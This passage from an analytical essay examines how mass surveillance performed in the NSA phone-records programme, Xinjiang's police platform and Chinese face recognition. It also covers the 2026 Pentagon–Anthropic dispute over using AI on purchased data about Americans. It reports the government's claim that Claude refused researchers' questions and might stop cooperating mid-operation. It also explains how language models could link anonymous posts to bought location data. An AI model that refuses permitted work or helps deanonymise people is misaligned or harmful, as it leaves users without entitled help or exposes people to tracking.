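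The other dissenter, Rachel Brand, thought the programme's main benefit was that the records would be available immediately if a major plot emerged. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which can be worth having even if never needed. Seven years without a success is weak evidence against this argument, because a programme that made a decisive difference once every ten years on average would still have about a 50% chance of not making one in seven years.

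But the Board pointed out that the programme had given no advance notice of three attempted attacks during those years: the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, and the failed car bomb in Times Square. The FBI could also get many of the same records through targeted requests, so the programme's benefit was limited to what it added to those requests.

Officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but did not know that he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. The Board called this "a failure to connect the dots, not a failure to collect enough dots". It replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have arranged for phone companies to be asked about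 any calls to it. The CIA also knew by early 2000 that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. In San Diego he was living with an FBI informant.

### The successor programme

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each suspect's number. The companies then supplied records of that number's contacts and of those contacts' own contacts. In 2017 the NSA still received 534 million records for 40 targets, or about 13 million per target. Each record covered a single call or text, and many were duplicates.

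The Board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. After receiving one, the FBI looked into a person and decided to take no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

The data was also unreliable. In 2018 the NSA discovered that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, some of which listed numbers that the suspects had never contacted. The NSA had requested the call records for such numbers too, and so received the records of people with no connection to any suspect. If three of a suspect's 75 listed contacts are wrong, and each of those three has 75 contacts, the next request brings in 225 strangers. The NSA could not separate the good records from the bad, so it began deleting everything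 it had collected under the new law since 2015. Another error followed in October 2018. The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, and its legal authority expired in March 2020.

### Reading selected foreigners' messages

The Board reached a very different conclusion in July 2014 about surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it judged valuable. Under this law, the NSA targets foreigners abroad and collects the content of their emails and calls with the help of American companies. A court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme, and in about 30 of the cases the Board reviewed, the government first learned of a suspect or plot from this information. In one of those cases, the source was Zazi's email to the courier.

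The NSA probably did better here partly because it chose its targets, since a known courier is far more likely than a random person to mention a plot in their mail. But searches of the phone records also had to start from a suspect, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The content of messages may matter as much. Zazi's email asked how to mix explosives, whereas a metadata record would have shown only that someone in Colorado had contacted someone in Pakistan. The FBI also had other ways to get an American's phone records, but fewer ways to read a foreign courier's email. Because the two programmes differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

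A programme that collected content in bulk would be a better test. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) describes one, SOMALGET, in which the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. It ran under a presidential order that involves no court supervision, and nobody has published an assessment of what it achieved.

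Some further evidence for selection comes from Section 702 itself. When Americans write to the NSA's targets, their messages end up in its databases too, and the FBI has searched for Americans there millions of times. In 2023 a majority of the Board again found the programme valuable but said the government had not shown that these searches were nearly as valuable as the programme overall.

The searches also gave the FBI power to investigate people it could already name. The court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. An investigator who already has a name does not need to find a few plotters among millions of people, so a database that rarely uncovers terrorists may still be very useful for investigating a known critic. The Board regarded harassment and blackmail as dangers of the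 phone-records programme too, although it saw no evidence that the NSA had used the records for either.

The NSA had about 89,000 targets under Section 702 in 2013 and, according to Just Security, nearly 350,000 in 2025. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection can continue under earlier court approvals until March 2027. In November, Mother Jones reported that the Trump administration was pressing Congress to renew the law before the new Democratic majority took over in January, because that majority would probably require warrants for more searches about Americans.

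### A warning that commanders did not believe

Intelligence can also fail when an agency already has the crucial document. In February 2025, the Israeli army published its inquiry into the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people. The army had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault well over a year before the attack, but officers considered it unrealistic because they believed Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. They expected a ground attack from at most eight points on the border, whereas Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The New York Times had earlier reported that an intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. On the night before the attack, the army noticed that Hamas fighters were switching their phones to Israeli SIM cards. Commanders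 discussed the signs overnight but did not expect an imminent attack.

### What cheap machine reading would repair

Defenders of the aggregation claim can object that none of these agencies had language models. The NSA's software could map who had called whom, but people had to work out what the calls meant. Just Security expects language models to help with that work, because they can combine thousands of documents and interpret slang and allusions that older tools missed.

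Call records contain no language to interpret, so a model would help by reading whatever else the government holds about the numbers' owners. If the government held 10,000 tokens of text about the owner of each of the 120 million numbers, reading it all at ten cents per million tokens would cost $120,000. The model could then rank the numbers by how suspicious their owners seemed, which no human workforce could have done.

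A better ranking of leads would have saved FBI agents many wasted visits in the programme's early years. The FBI later checked a sample of the tips it had received from the NSA's secret surveillance between 2001 and 2004, and found that 1.2% had contributed significantly to a case. But the number of leads was only part of the problem. Between 2006 and 2009 the NSA passed on only about 2,900 numbers from the phone records, fewer than three a day, and these led to almost nothing the FBI could not have learned otherwise. A model might have picked better numbers, but only if the records contained some sign of a plot.

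Messages would be more likely to contain such signs. A model that read every American's email might have noticed Zazi even if no one had been watching the courier, though it would also have flagged many innocent people. The phone-records programme provides no evidence either way, because the NSA did not collect the content of calls under it.

Machine reading would help less with poor data. A model might detect an impossible date or a number with too few digits, but to identify a plausible record of a call that never took place, the NSA would still have had to compare it with another source, such as the phone company's bills. A model also couldn't analyse the 70% of call records that the NSA never received.

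Mihdhar's case best supports the claim. The CIA had his name and knew about his visa, and he was living with an FBI informant. A system that could search both agencies' files might have connected these facts within minutes. But the agencies would first have had to give it access, and their failure to share information was the original problem.

Wrong assumptions are harder to correct. A model could have compared every Hamas exercise with the captured plan and reported each match without the career risk a person faces. But an analyst had already made that comparison, and her superiors did not believe it. They might have taken a machine more seriously, or dismissed it after a few false alarms. A model trained on the army's own assessments might also have reproduced the army's assumption that Hamas was deterred.

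Trusting a model too much would also be dangerous. Just Security warns that analysts may rely on a confident answer even when the evidence is weak, and that models sometimes invent facts or give different answers to the same question. American intelligence reports must cite sources that a reader can check. Some AI systems can already quote the documents they used, which would let an analyst catch an invented message. The quotations would not show whether a real message was a threat or a joke. If someone the model flags never attacks anyone, nobody can be sure whether the model was wrong or something changed the person's mind.

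Models may make it much easier to investigate people who are not hiding. Under Section 702, the rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types in a name, email address or other identifier, and the system logs the search. An analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest. As Just Security points out, the model could find the organisers from the meaning of their messages, even if they never used the word "protest" and nobody had entered their names.

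## Police databases and face recognition in China

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, police and other officials could send people to a camp on their own authority, whereas an FBI agent who received a number from the phone records needed evidence that would convince a court before anyone went to prison. The Xinjiang officials mainly targeted Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, about 13 million people, and by credible estimates the camps held up to a million of them in the late 2010s. Officials got many of the names from a computer system that combined records about everyone in the region.

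### Which records the platform combined

China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, built the system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Human Rights Watch report. The group obtained the app that officials used to communicate with the platform and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. The code shows what the app prompted officials to find out and do. The researchers had no password for the central system, so they learned less about how it chose which people to flag.

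The platform linked the data it held on each person to their national identity number. It tracked the locations of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and drew on data from cameras, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. At some checkpoints, machines secretly collected identifying codes from the phones of people walking through. Officials added what they learned on home visits, including people's blood type and height.

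Some alerts depended on combining these records. In July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang began requiring drivers to swipe their identity cards. Together, a petrol purchase and the car's registration can show that someone is driving another person's car, which neither record shows alone. The platform reported such mismatches, and an official then had to find out whether the driver had borrowed, hired or bought the car.

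Other alerts concerned people who used a lot of electricity, stayed abroad too long, or had a phone that the platform could no longer locate. The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who enthusiastically collected money for mosques, had stopped using a smartphone, or seldom used their front door. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and Skype.

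Much of this appeared to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate". But James Mulvenon, an American expert on Chinese government documents, told ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment. The central system may be more sophisticated than the app, but apart from face recognition, few of the app's alerts would need more than a simple rule.

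### From an alert to a camp

Each alert appeared as a task in an app on an official's phone. If the alert was for unusual electricity use, the official asked the household for a reason, picked one from a menu (new appliances, renovation, farming), and decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information about a person, hold them for questioning, or arrest them immediately. The app also recorded the officials' locations and scored their performance.

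A leaked government bulletin shows that the platform flagged 24,412 people in part of southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, together about two thirds of those flagged. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Officials could not find some of the rest, and others had died, and someone else was using their identity cards. By comparison, the NSA passed the FBI about 2,900 numbers from its phone records in three years.

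A hacker took files on Konasheher county from police computers and gave them to the researcher Adrian Zenz. They include a spreadsheet of almost everyone in the county. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) used it to calculate that 12.3 to 12.7% of adults from ethnic minorities were in a camp, detention centre or prison. ICIJ reports that this was about 23,000 people.

The Chinese government called the bulletins a fabrication and said the camps were training centres that people could leave to visit their families. Mulvenon judged the bulletins authentic. Zenz works for an anti-communist foundation, but journalists from more than a dozen news organisations examined his files independently, and a forger would have had to invent thousands of photographs and police records that were consistent with one another.

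### How often the alerts were wrong

The platform was bad at finding terrorists. Human Rights Watch (2020) studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. One of them, "Ms. T", had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse even these people of any part in violence. Four out of five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done. The rest, about 2% of the whole list, had downloaded or shared banned material themselves. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz's study of another leaked file, all 311 detainees had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned.

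Searches of people's phones were similarly crude. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced people to install an app that searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. The app looked for about 50,000 files on a police list by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, but altering a file changes its hash, so the method misses altered copies, such as a video shortened by a second. It also can't show why someone has a file.

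The app found matches on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch identified files that called for violence on 56 of them (4%) and common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, on 12%. If all 56 owners had been planning attacks and nobody else had, 96% of the matches would have been false alarms. Human Rights Watch could not identify the files on nearly half the phones, so more of them may have held calls for violence.

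Local officials were supposed to verify the alerts, but one of them told Human Rights Watch that every area had a quota of arrests. To fill it, officials detained drunks, people who argued with their neighbours, and people they considered lazy, and labelled them extremists. Later, tired and perhaps ashamed, they began to clear people by asking leading questions. When the platform lost track of a villager, an official would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, report that all was well. Some of the information officials sent back to the platform was therefore false too.

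### Why the errors did not weaken control

An advertiser can act on poor guesses because it loses little money when they are wrong. In Xinjiang, wrong guesses did enormous harm to the people sent to camps and their families, but almost none to the officials who made them. An official who let a suspect go, however, could be detained for disloyalty. If missing a suspect seemed a thousand times worse to that official than detaining an innocent person, a 0.1% chance that a suspicion was right was enough reason to detain someone. The leaked documents encouraged this attitude by instructing officials to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion.

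Errors may have added to the fear. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that state terror works partly because people don't know when they have done something wrong. Many people who had left Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours.

Completely random arrests, however, would give nobody a reason to obey, just as the Vastaamo patients had little reason to pay when paying would barely lower the risk of publication. Suppose that 30% of people who keep WhatsApp end up in a camp, compared with 10% of those who delete it. People then have a strong reason to delete it, even though doing so doesn't guarantee their safety. The alerts needed only a loose connection with what the government wanted to stop to change how people behaved.

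The Chinese government credits its policies with ending terrorist attacks in Xinjiang. Even if the policies did end the attacks, that doesn't show that the platform picked the right people. Locking up one adult in eight at random would also catch about one in eight would-be attackers and frighten many of the others.

### Face recognition and later protests

Xinjiang's camps, checkpoints and platform all expanded at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the technology added. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect of face recognition across China. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to local police contracts with face-recognition companies.

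Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, its police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. The increase came mainly after the unrest, which suggests police were responding to it.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced later protests. Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder, rain and visibility help to predict whether people elsewhere will protest too. The researchers combined 18 weather measures with unrest in other places to estimate how likely protests were in each prefecture, then tested whether the same conditions led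 to less unrest where police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = β₁*A* + β₂*W* + β₃(*A* × *W*) + other factors

Here *W* is how favourable conditions are to protest, and *A* is the amount of face recognition the police have bought so far, both measured in standard deviations. The researchers estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, unrest rises by 0.92 for each standard deviation of *W*. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition, it rises by 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half when the researchers measured face recognition and high-resolution cameras together, but cameras alone had no clear effect.

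Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so prefectures with more face recognition may have differed in other ways that reduced protests. Beraja and colleagues found that face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect, which is evidence against the idea that modern, well-run local governments had fewer protests anyway. Past unrest and police hiring didn't explain the result either. But the estimates are imprecise. With all the controls included, the reduction could be anything from about 2% to 54%, and the difference between police and non-police purchases could be due to chance.

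The technology also seems to have saved labour. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues don't believe China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The study also offers some evidence that power gained from data can reinforce itself. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including programs for commercial customers. The contracts brought them money and possibly access to police data. The number of programs doesn't measure their quality, though, and the study can't show how long such growth would last.

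### Arresting opponents instead of winning them over

In 2021 the political scientist Xu Xu proposed that a ruler who can't tell opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population content, for example by paying for schools and hospitals. In this account, once digital surveillance identifies the opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 households would join an uprising. Spending $100 on every household would cost $100,000, while finding and jailing the 20 people at $2,000 each would cost $40,000.

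Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

Xinjiang fits less well with the theory that better information makes repression more selective, because better data there came alongside mass detention. A likely reason is that the government wanted to change the religion and loyalties of a whole people, so it had little need to separate opponents from the rest. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information about genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the region's police data platform.

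### The protests of November 2022

In November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed strict Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Police had searched 1.2 million phones in the city, but surveillance did not prevent a march there the day after the fire, or the protests that soon followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper and some called for President Xi Jinping to resign. Within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the rapid spread of the virus and a weak economy had given it other reasons to do so.

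Police were much better at finding the protesters afterwards. The New York Times described a man in Beijing who had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way home. The police phoned the next day and told him his phone had been near the protest. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door. In other cases, officers seem to have searched people's phones by hand, as Human Rights Watch noted in 2023.

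Tracing people after a protest is much easier than predicting who will join one, because the base rate is much higher. If 1,000 of the 5,000 phones near a protest belong to protesters, one name in five is correct before any further analysis, and the police can question all 5,000 people if they want. If the police instead search Beijing's more than 20 million residents for 1,000 people who will protest next week, the base rate is less than one in 20,000. Being traced may deter people from joining the next protest, but only after the government has had to deal with the first.

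### What the Stasi knew

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, so about one East German in 60 worked for it. Xinjiang's authorities still needed so many people even with their platform. Since 2014 they have sent 200,000 officials, in addition to the police, to make regular home visits, or one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims. The comparison is rough because these officials had other duties and may not all have served at the same time.

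This knowledge did not save the East German government. In June 1989 the Stasi estimated that opposition groups had about 2,500 active members. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody ordered them to stop the march, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Once the government was unwilling to shoot, lists of organisers were of little use against a crowd mostly of people who had never organised anything.

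The surveillance also did lasting economic damage, according to a 2021 study by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch. Each regional Stasi office had its own recruitment policy, so the number of informers per head could differ sharply between neighbouring counties that were otherwise similar. After reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. A second comparison, which controlled for lasting differences between counties, linked more informers to less self-employment, fewer patents, higher unemployment and greater population loss through the 1990s and beyond.

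A government that spies on its citizens may therefore weaken the economy that pays for the spying. Face recognition may have less of this effect. Informers were colleagues and friends, so discovering them gave people a reason to distrust everyone they knew, and cameras may not do that.

### Listening without listeners

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in Slate in December 2023 that AI would remove the limit human labour places on spying. He uses "surveillance" for tracking where people go and whom they meet, and "spying" for finding out what they say. Phones and the internet made it easy to watch everybody, but until recently a person had to listen to the recordings. Language models can transcribe and summarise them, and answer questions about millions of conversations, such as who has begun to complain about a policy.

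The low price of machine reading supports Schneier's argument. Most of the alerts in Xinjiang were also based on surveillance in his sense. The entry for Ms. T gave the length of her foreign calls in seconds but not their content. A language model could have identified an ordinary conversation between sisters from a transcript. But the police could have learned that by ringing the number, as Human Rights Watch did, and they detained her anyway.

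Some evidence of language models in Chinese censorship and policing has emerged since 2025. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on an unprotected online database of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text for a language model to check for politically sensitive content. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which a simple keyword filter would probably miss.

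That October, OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help writing a proposal for a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built the system. In February 2026 it described another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose notes mentioned hundreds of staff working to harass critics abroad.

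These examples show that officials and companies want to use language models, but not how accurate the models are or how many arrests they lead to. Older methods are also still in use. Human Rights Watch (2025) reviewed more than 60 reported cases since 2021 in which Tibetans got into trouble over using their phones, and linked the cases to mass phone searches and compulsory government apps.

### How much came from the analysis

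Mass detention doesn't require computers. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police used card files and forced confessions to arrest about 1.5 million people, partly to meet regional quotas. Xinjiang had quotas too, and if officials were willing to meet them by detaining drunks and quarrelsome neighbours, they could probably have filled most of the camps without the platform. With the platform, officials got names faster and could more easily find people with relatives abroad, but the power to detain came from the police, the guards and the absence of independent courts.

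The analysis probably mattered more for people outside the camps. Under Mao Zedong, the government tied people to the places where they were registered, which would badly damage an economy that needs workers to move. The platform allowed police to restrict some people's movements while letting others travel. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police advised him to avoid public places. They could restrict him without a cell or a guard only because the mall's equipment was connected to their list and officers were close enough to respond.

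The best available estimate is that a large increase in face recognition across China reduced the effect of protest-friendly conditions by about a quarter. That estimate applies only to police forces that already had officers and cells. The hacker who broke into the Konasheher police computers obtained records on almost everyone in the county, but gained no control over those people and could use the files only to expose the police.

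## The Pentagon, Anthropic and data bought from brokers

Unlike police in Xinjiang, who needed nobody's permission to combine records about the people they watched, American agencies answer to courts and depend on private companies for the best AI models. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department blacklisted the company. By most accounts, the talks finally failed over records that the government can legally buy from data brokers.

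### What the government buys

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell this data to the armed forces, among other buyers. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which its staff could search with the agency's internal approval and without a warrant. The agency said they had done so five times.

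*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed in support of Anthropic, lists other purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. Military customers also bought data from X-Mode, which paid app developers to include its code in their apps. One of those apps, for Muslim prayer, had more than 98 million downloads worldwide.

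Several parts of the department, including the NSA and US Cyber Command, have also bought netflow records. Each record shows which two internet addresses exchanged data and when, so it can reveal that someone visited a debt adviser's website but not what they read there. One database on sale reportedly gains more than 100 billion records a day from around the world, in some cases with browsing histories and the contents of messages. At 20 tokens a record, the cheapest language models of 2025 could read a day's intake for about $200,000, though ordinary software could discard most of it first.

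The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. According to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, other buyers include the tax authority (the IRS), the FBI and the border agency. As reasons for buying, they say that such data can provide intelligence on foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and that government task forces have warned for decades that agencies would fall behind without open sources. But a 2022 report from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies conceded that the data could "be misused to pry into private lives".

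### What a language model adds

Intelligence agencies combined such records long before language models existed, using software such as Palantir's Gotham. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (July 2026), Faiza Patel explains that the older systems typically joined data sets through a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number. A system that works this way cannot link a location file that contains only device codes to a forum that contains only usernames.

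A language model can help link a person's posts to their phone. If someone's posts mention night shifts at a certain hospital, a climbing gym and a week in Lisbon, the model can turn these remarks into places and dates. Ordinary software can then search bought location data for a device that was in all of those places at those times. A few such points are usually enough to single out one phone. Researchers have shown that models can match anonymous posts to public profiles, but those tests did not use bought location data, so the error rate for matching posts to phones is unknown.

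An analyst can also search for everyone with a particular trait. Patel's examples are people with "unAmerican" views, people likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement, and people likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Searching the NSA's phone-records programme required a suspect's number, whereas a search for a trait needs no suspect. The people it finds may have done nothing except write something that a model associates with the trait.

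The model's answers may be wrong without any sign that they are uncertain. Patel cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%. If a model gives 1,000 names with 90% confidence and only 60% are right, the list contains 400 wrong names, not the 100 the analyst expects. The analyst may also have the same incentive as the officials in Xinjiang, though a much weaker one, because missing a real threat can bring more blame than acting on a false one. A person could be put on a watchlist, face extra questioning at the border or have an immigration application refused because of a mistake.

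### How the talks broke down

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. In September, during negotiations over putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

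On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive publicly argued the company's side of the dispute in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for mass domestic surveillance. Where such surveillance was legal, he argued, that was only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a vast scale.

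Amodei also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the use Anthropic feared (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*).

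Press accounts of the last day of talks, 27 February, suggest that the two sides meant different things by the term. The Decoder summarises two of them. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon offered that morning to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened its promises in earlier drafts, but by the afternoon it was clear that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans. The New York Times reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data such as locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic's longer list included people's questions to chatbots, Google searches and card payments.

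These accounts come partly from unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, and the draft contracts are not public. If the accounts are right, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not on data that anyone can buy. Intercepted messages are usually more intimate than browsing records, but a court supervises collection under that law and does not supervise data purchases.

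Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the quarrel was about "personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". He said the department already had sufficient rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

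### Two courts and two laws

Early in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in San Francisco on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). She also blocked the president's government-wide ban.

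A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law that Judge Lin considered requires the government to show a bad motive. The appeals court held that the second law does not, and that the department needed only a reasonable fear that the product might fail it.

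The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had once said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a model might stop cooperating during a military operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law required malice too.

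Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes some weaknesses in the government's case. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018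 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). News reports up to 5 December mention no decision.

Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. Lin ruled on retaliation, and the appeals court on a supplier's reliability. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Other AI companies will probably consider that figure when the government asks them to remove a restriction.

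### OpenAI's terms and the eight agreements

OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it first published, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After critics pointed out how much this might permit, OpenAI and the department added language on 2 March that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

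Besides relying on the department's promise, OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud system with its own filters, and some of its engineers have security clearance to work alongside the government. This arrangement could let the company notice and block forbidden uses, which it could not do if it handed over a copy of the model.

OpenAI's account of the negotiations differs from the press reports about Anthropic. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that the Pentagon had not asked the company to support analysis of bulk data bought from brokers, and that the contract did not permit it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The Pentagon may have asked Anthropic but not OpenAI. But Mulligan's statement is hard to reconcile with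 the Defense Intelligence Agency's memo, which describes a database of Americans' locations and the procedure for searching it.

*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) shows how the Pentagon could obey the new wording and still analyse a lot of data on Americans. The contract forbids "deliberate" tracking, but agencies usually describe the Americans in a purchased data set as incidental. If only 1% of the prayer app's 98 million users were American, a buyer interested in foreigners would still receive the locations of nearly a million Americans.

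The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Suppose a military unit buys a file of phone locations near the Mexican border to study smuggling. If it later uses a model to find which of those phones were also at a protest in Chicago, the government could argue that this is a search of existing records and not surveillance. Laperruque says the contract leaves such cases unclear because the laws it cites don't generally define "tracking" or "monitoring".

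OpenAI and its critics also disagree about what would happen if the rules changed. Fortune (2026) quotes an objection that nothing in the published terms would stop the department from changing the policies the contract relies on. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the wording OpenAI has published, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date. The surveillance laws appear with the year Congress first passed them, although Congress has amended them many times since.

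On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says only that the systems are for "lawful operational use". Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing else about the terms. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were the same, whether OpenAI's contract still had the wording it had agreed to on 28 February, and whether the department was using AI to analyse commercially acquired data or bulk data on Americans.

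Anthropic's refusal kept Claude, but not AI in general, out of this work. A supplier can prevent a use of AI only if no rival will sell something nearly as good. The government could also run a model that anyone can download, in which case no company could monitor how it was used.

### Buying what a court would have to order

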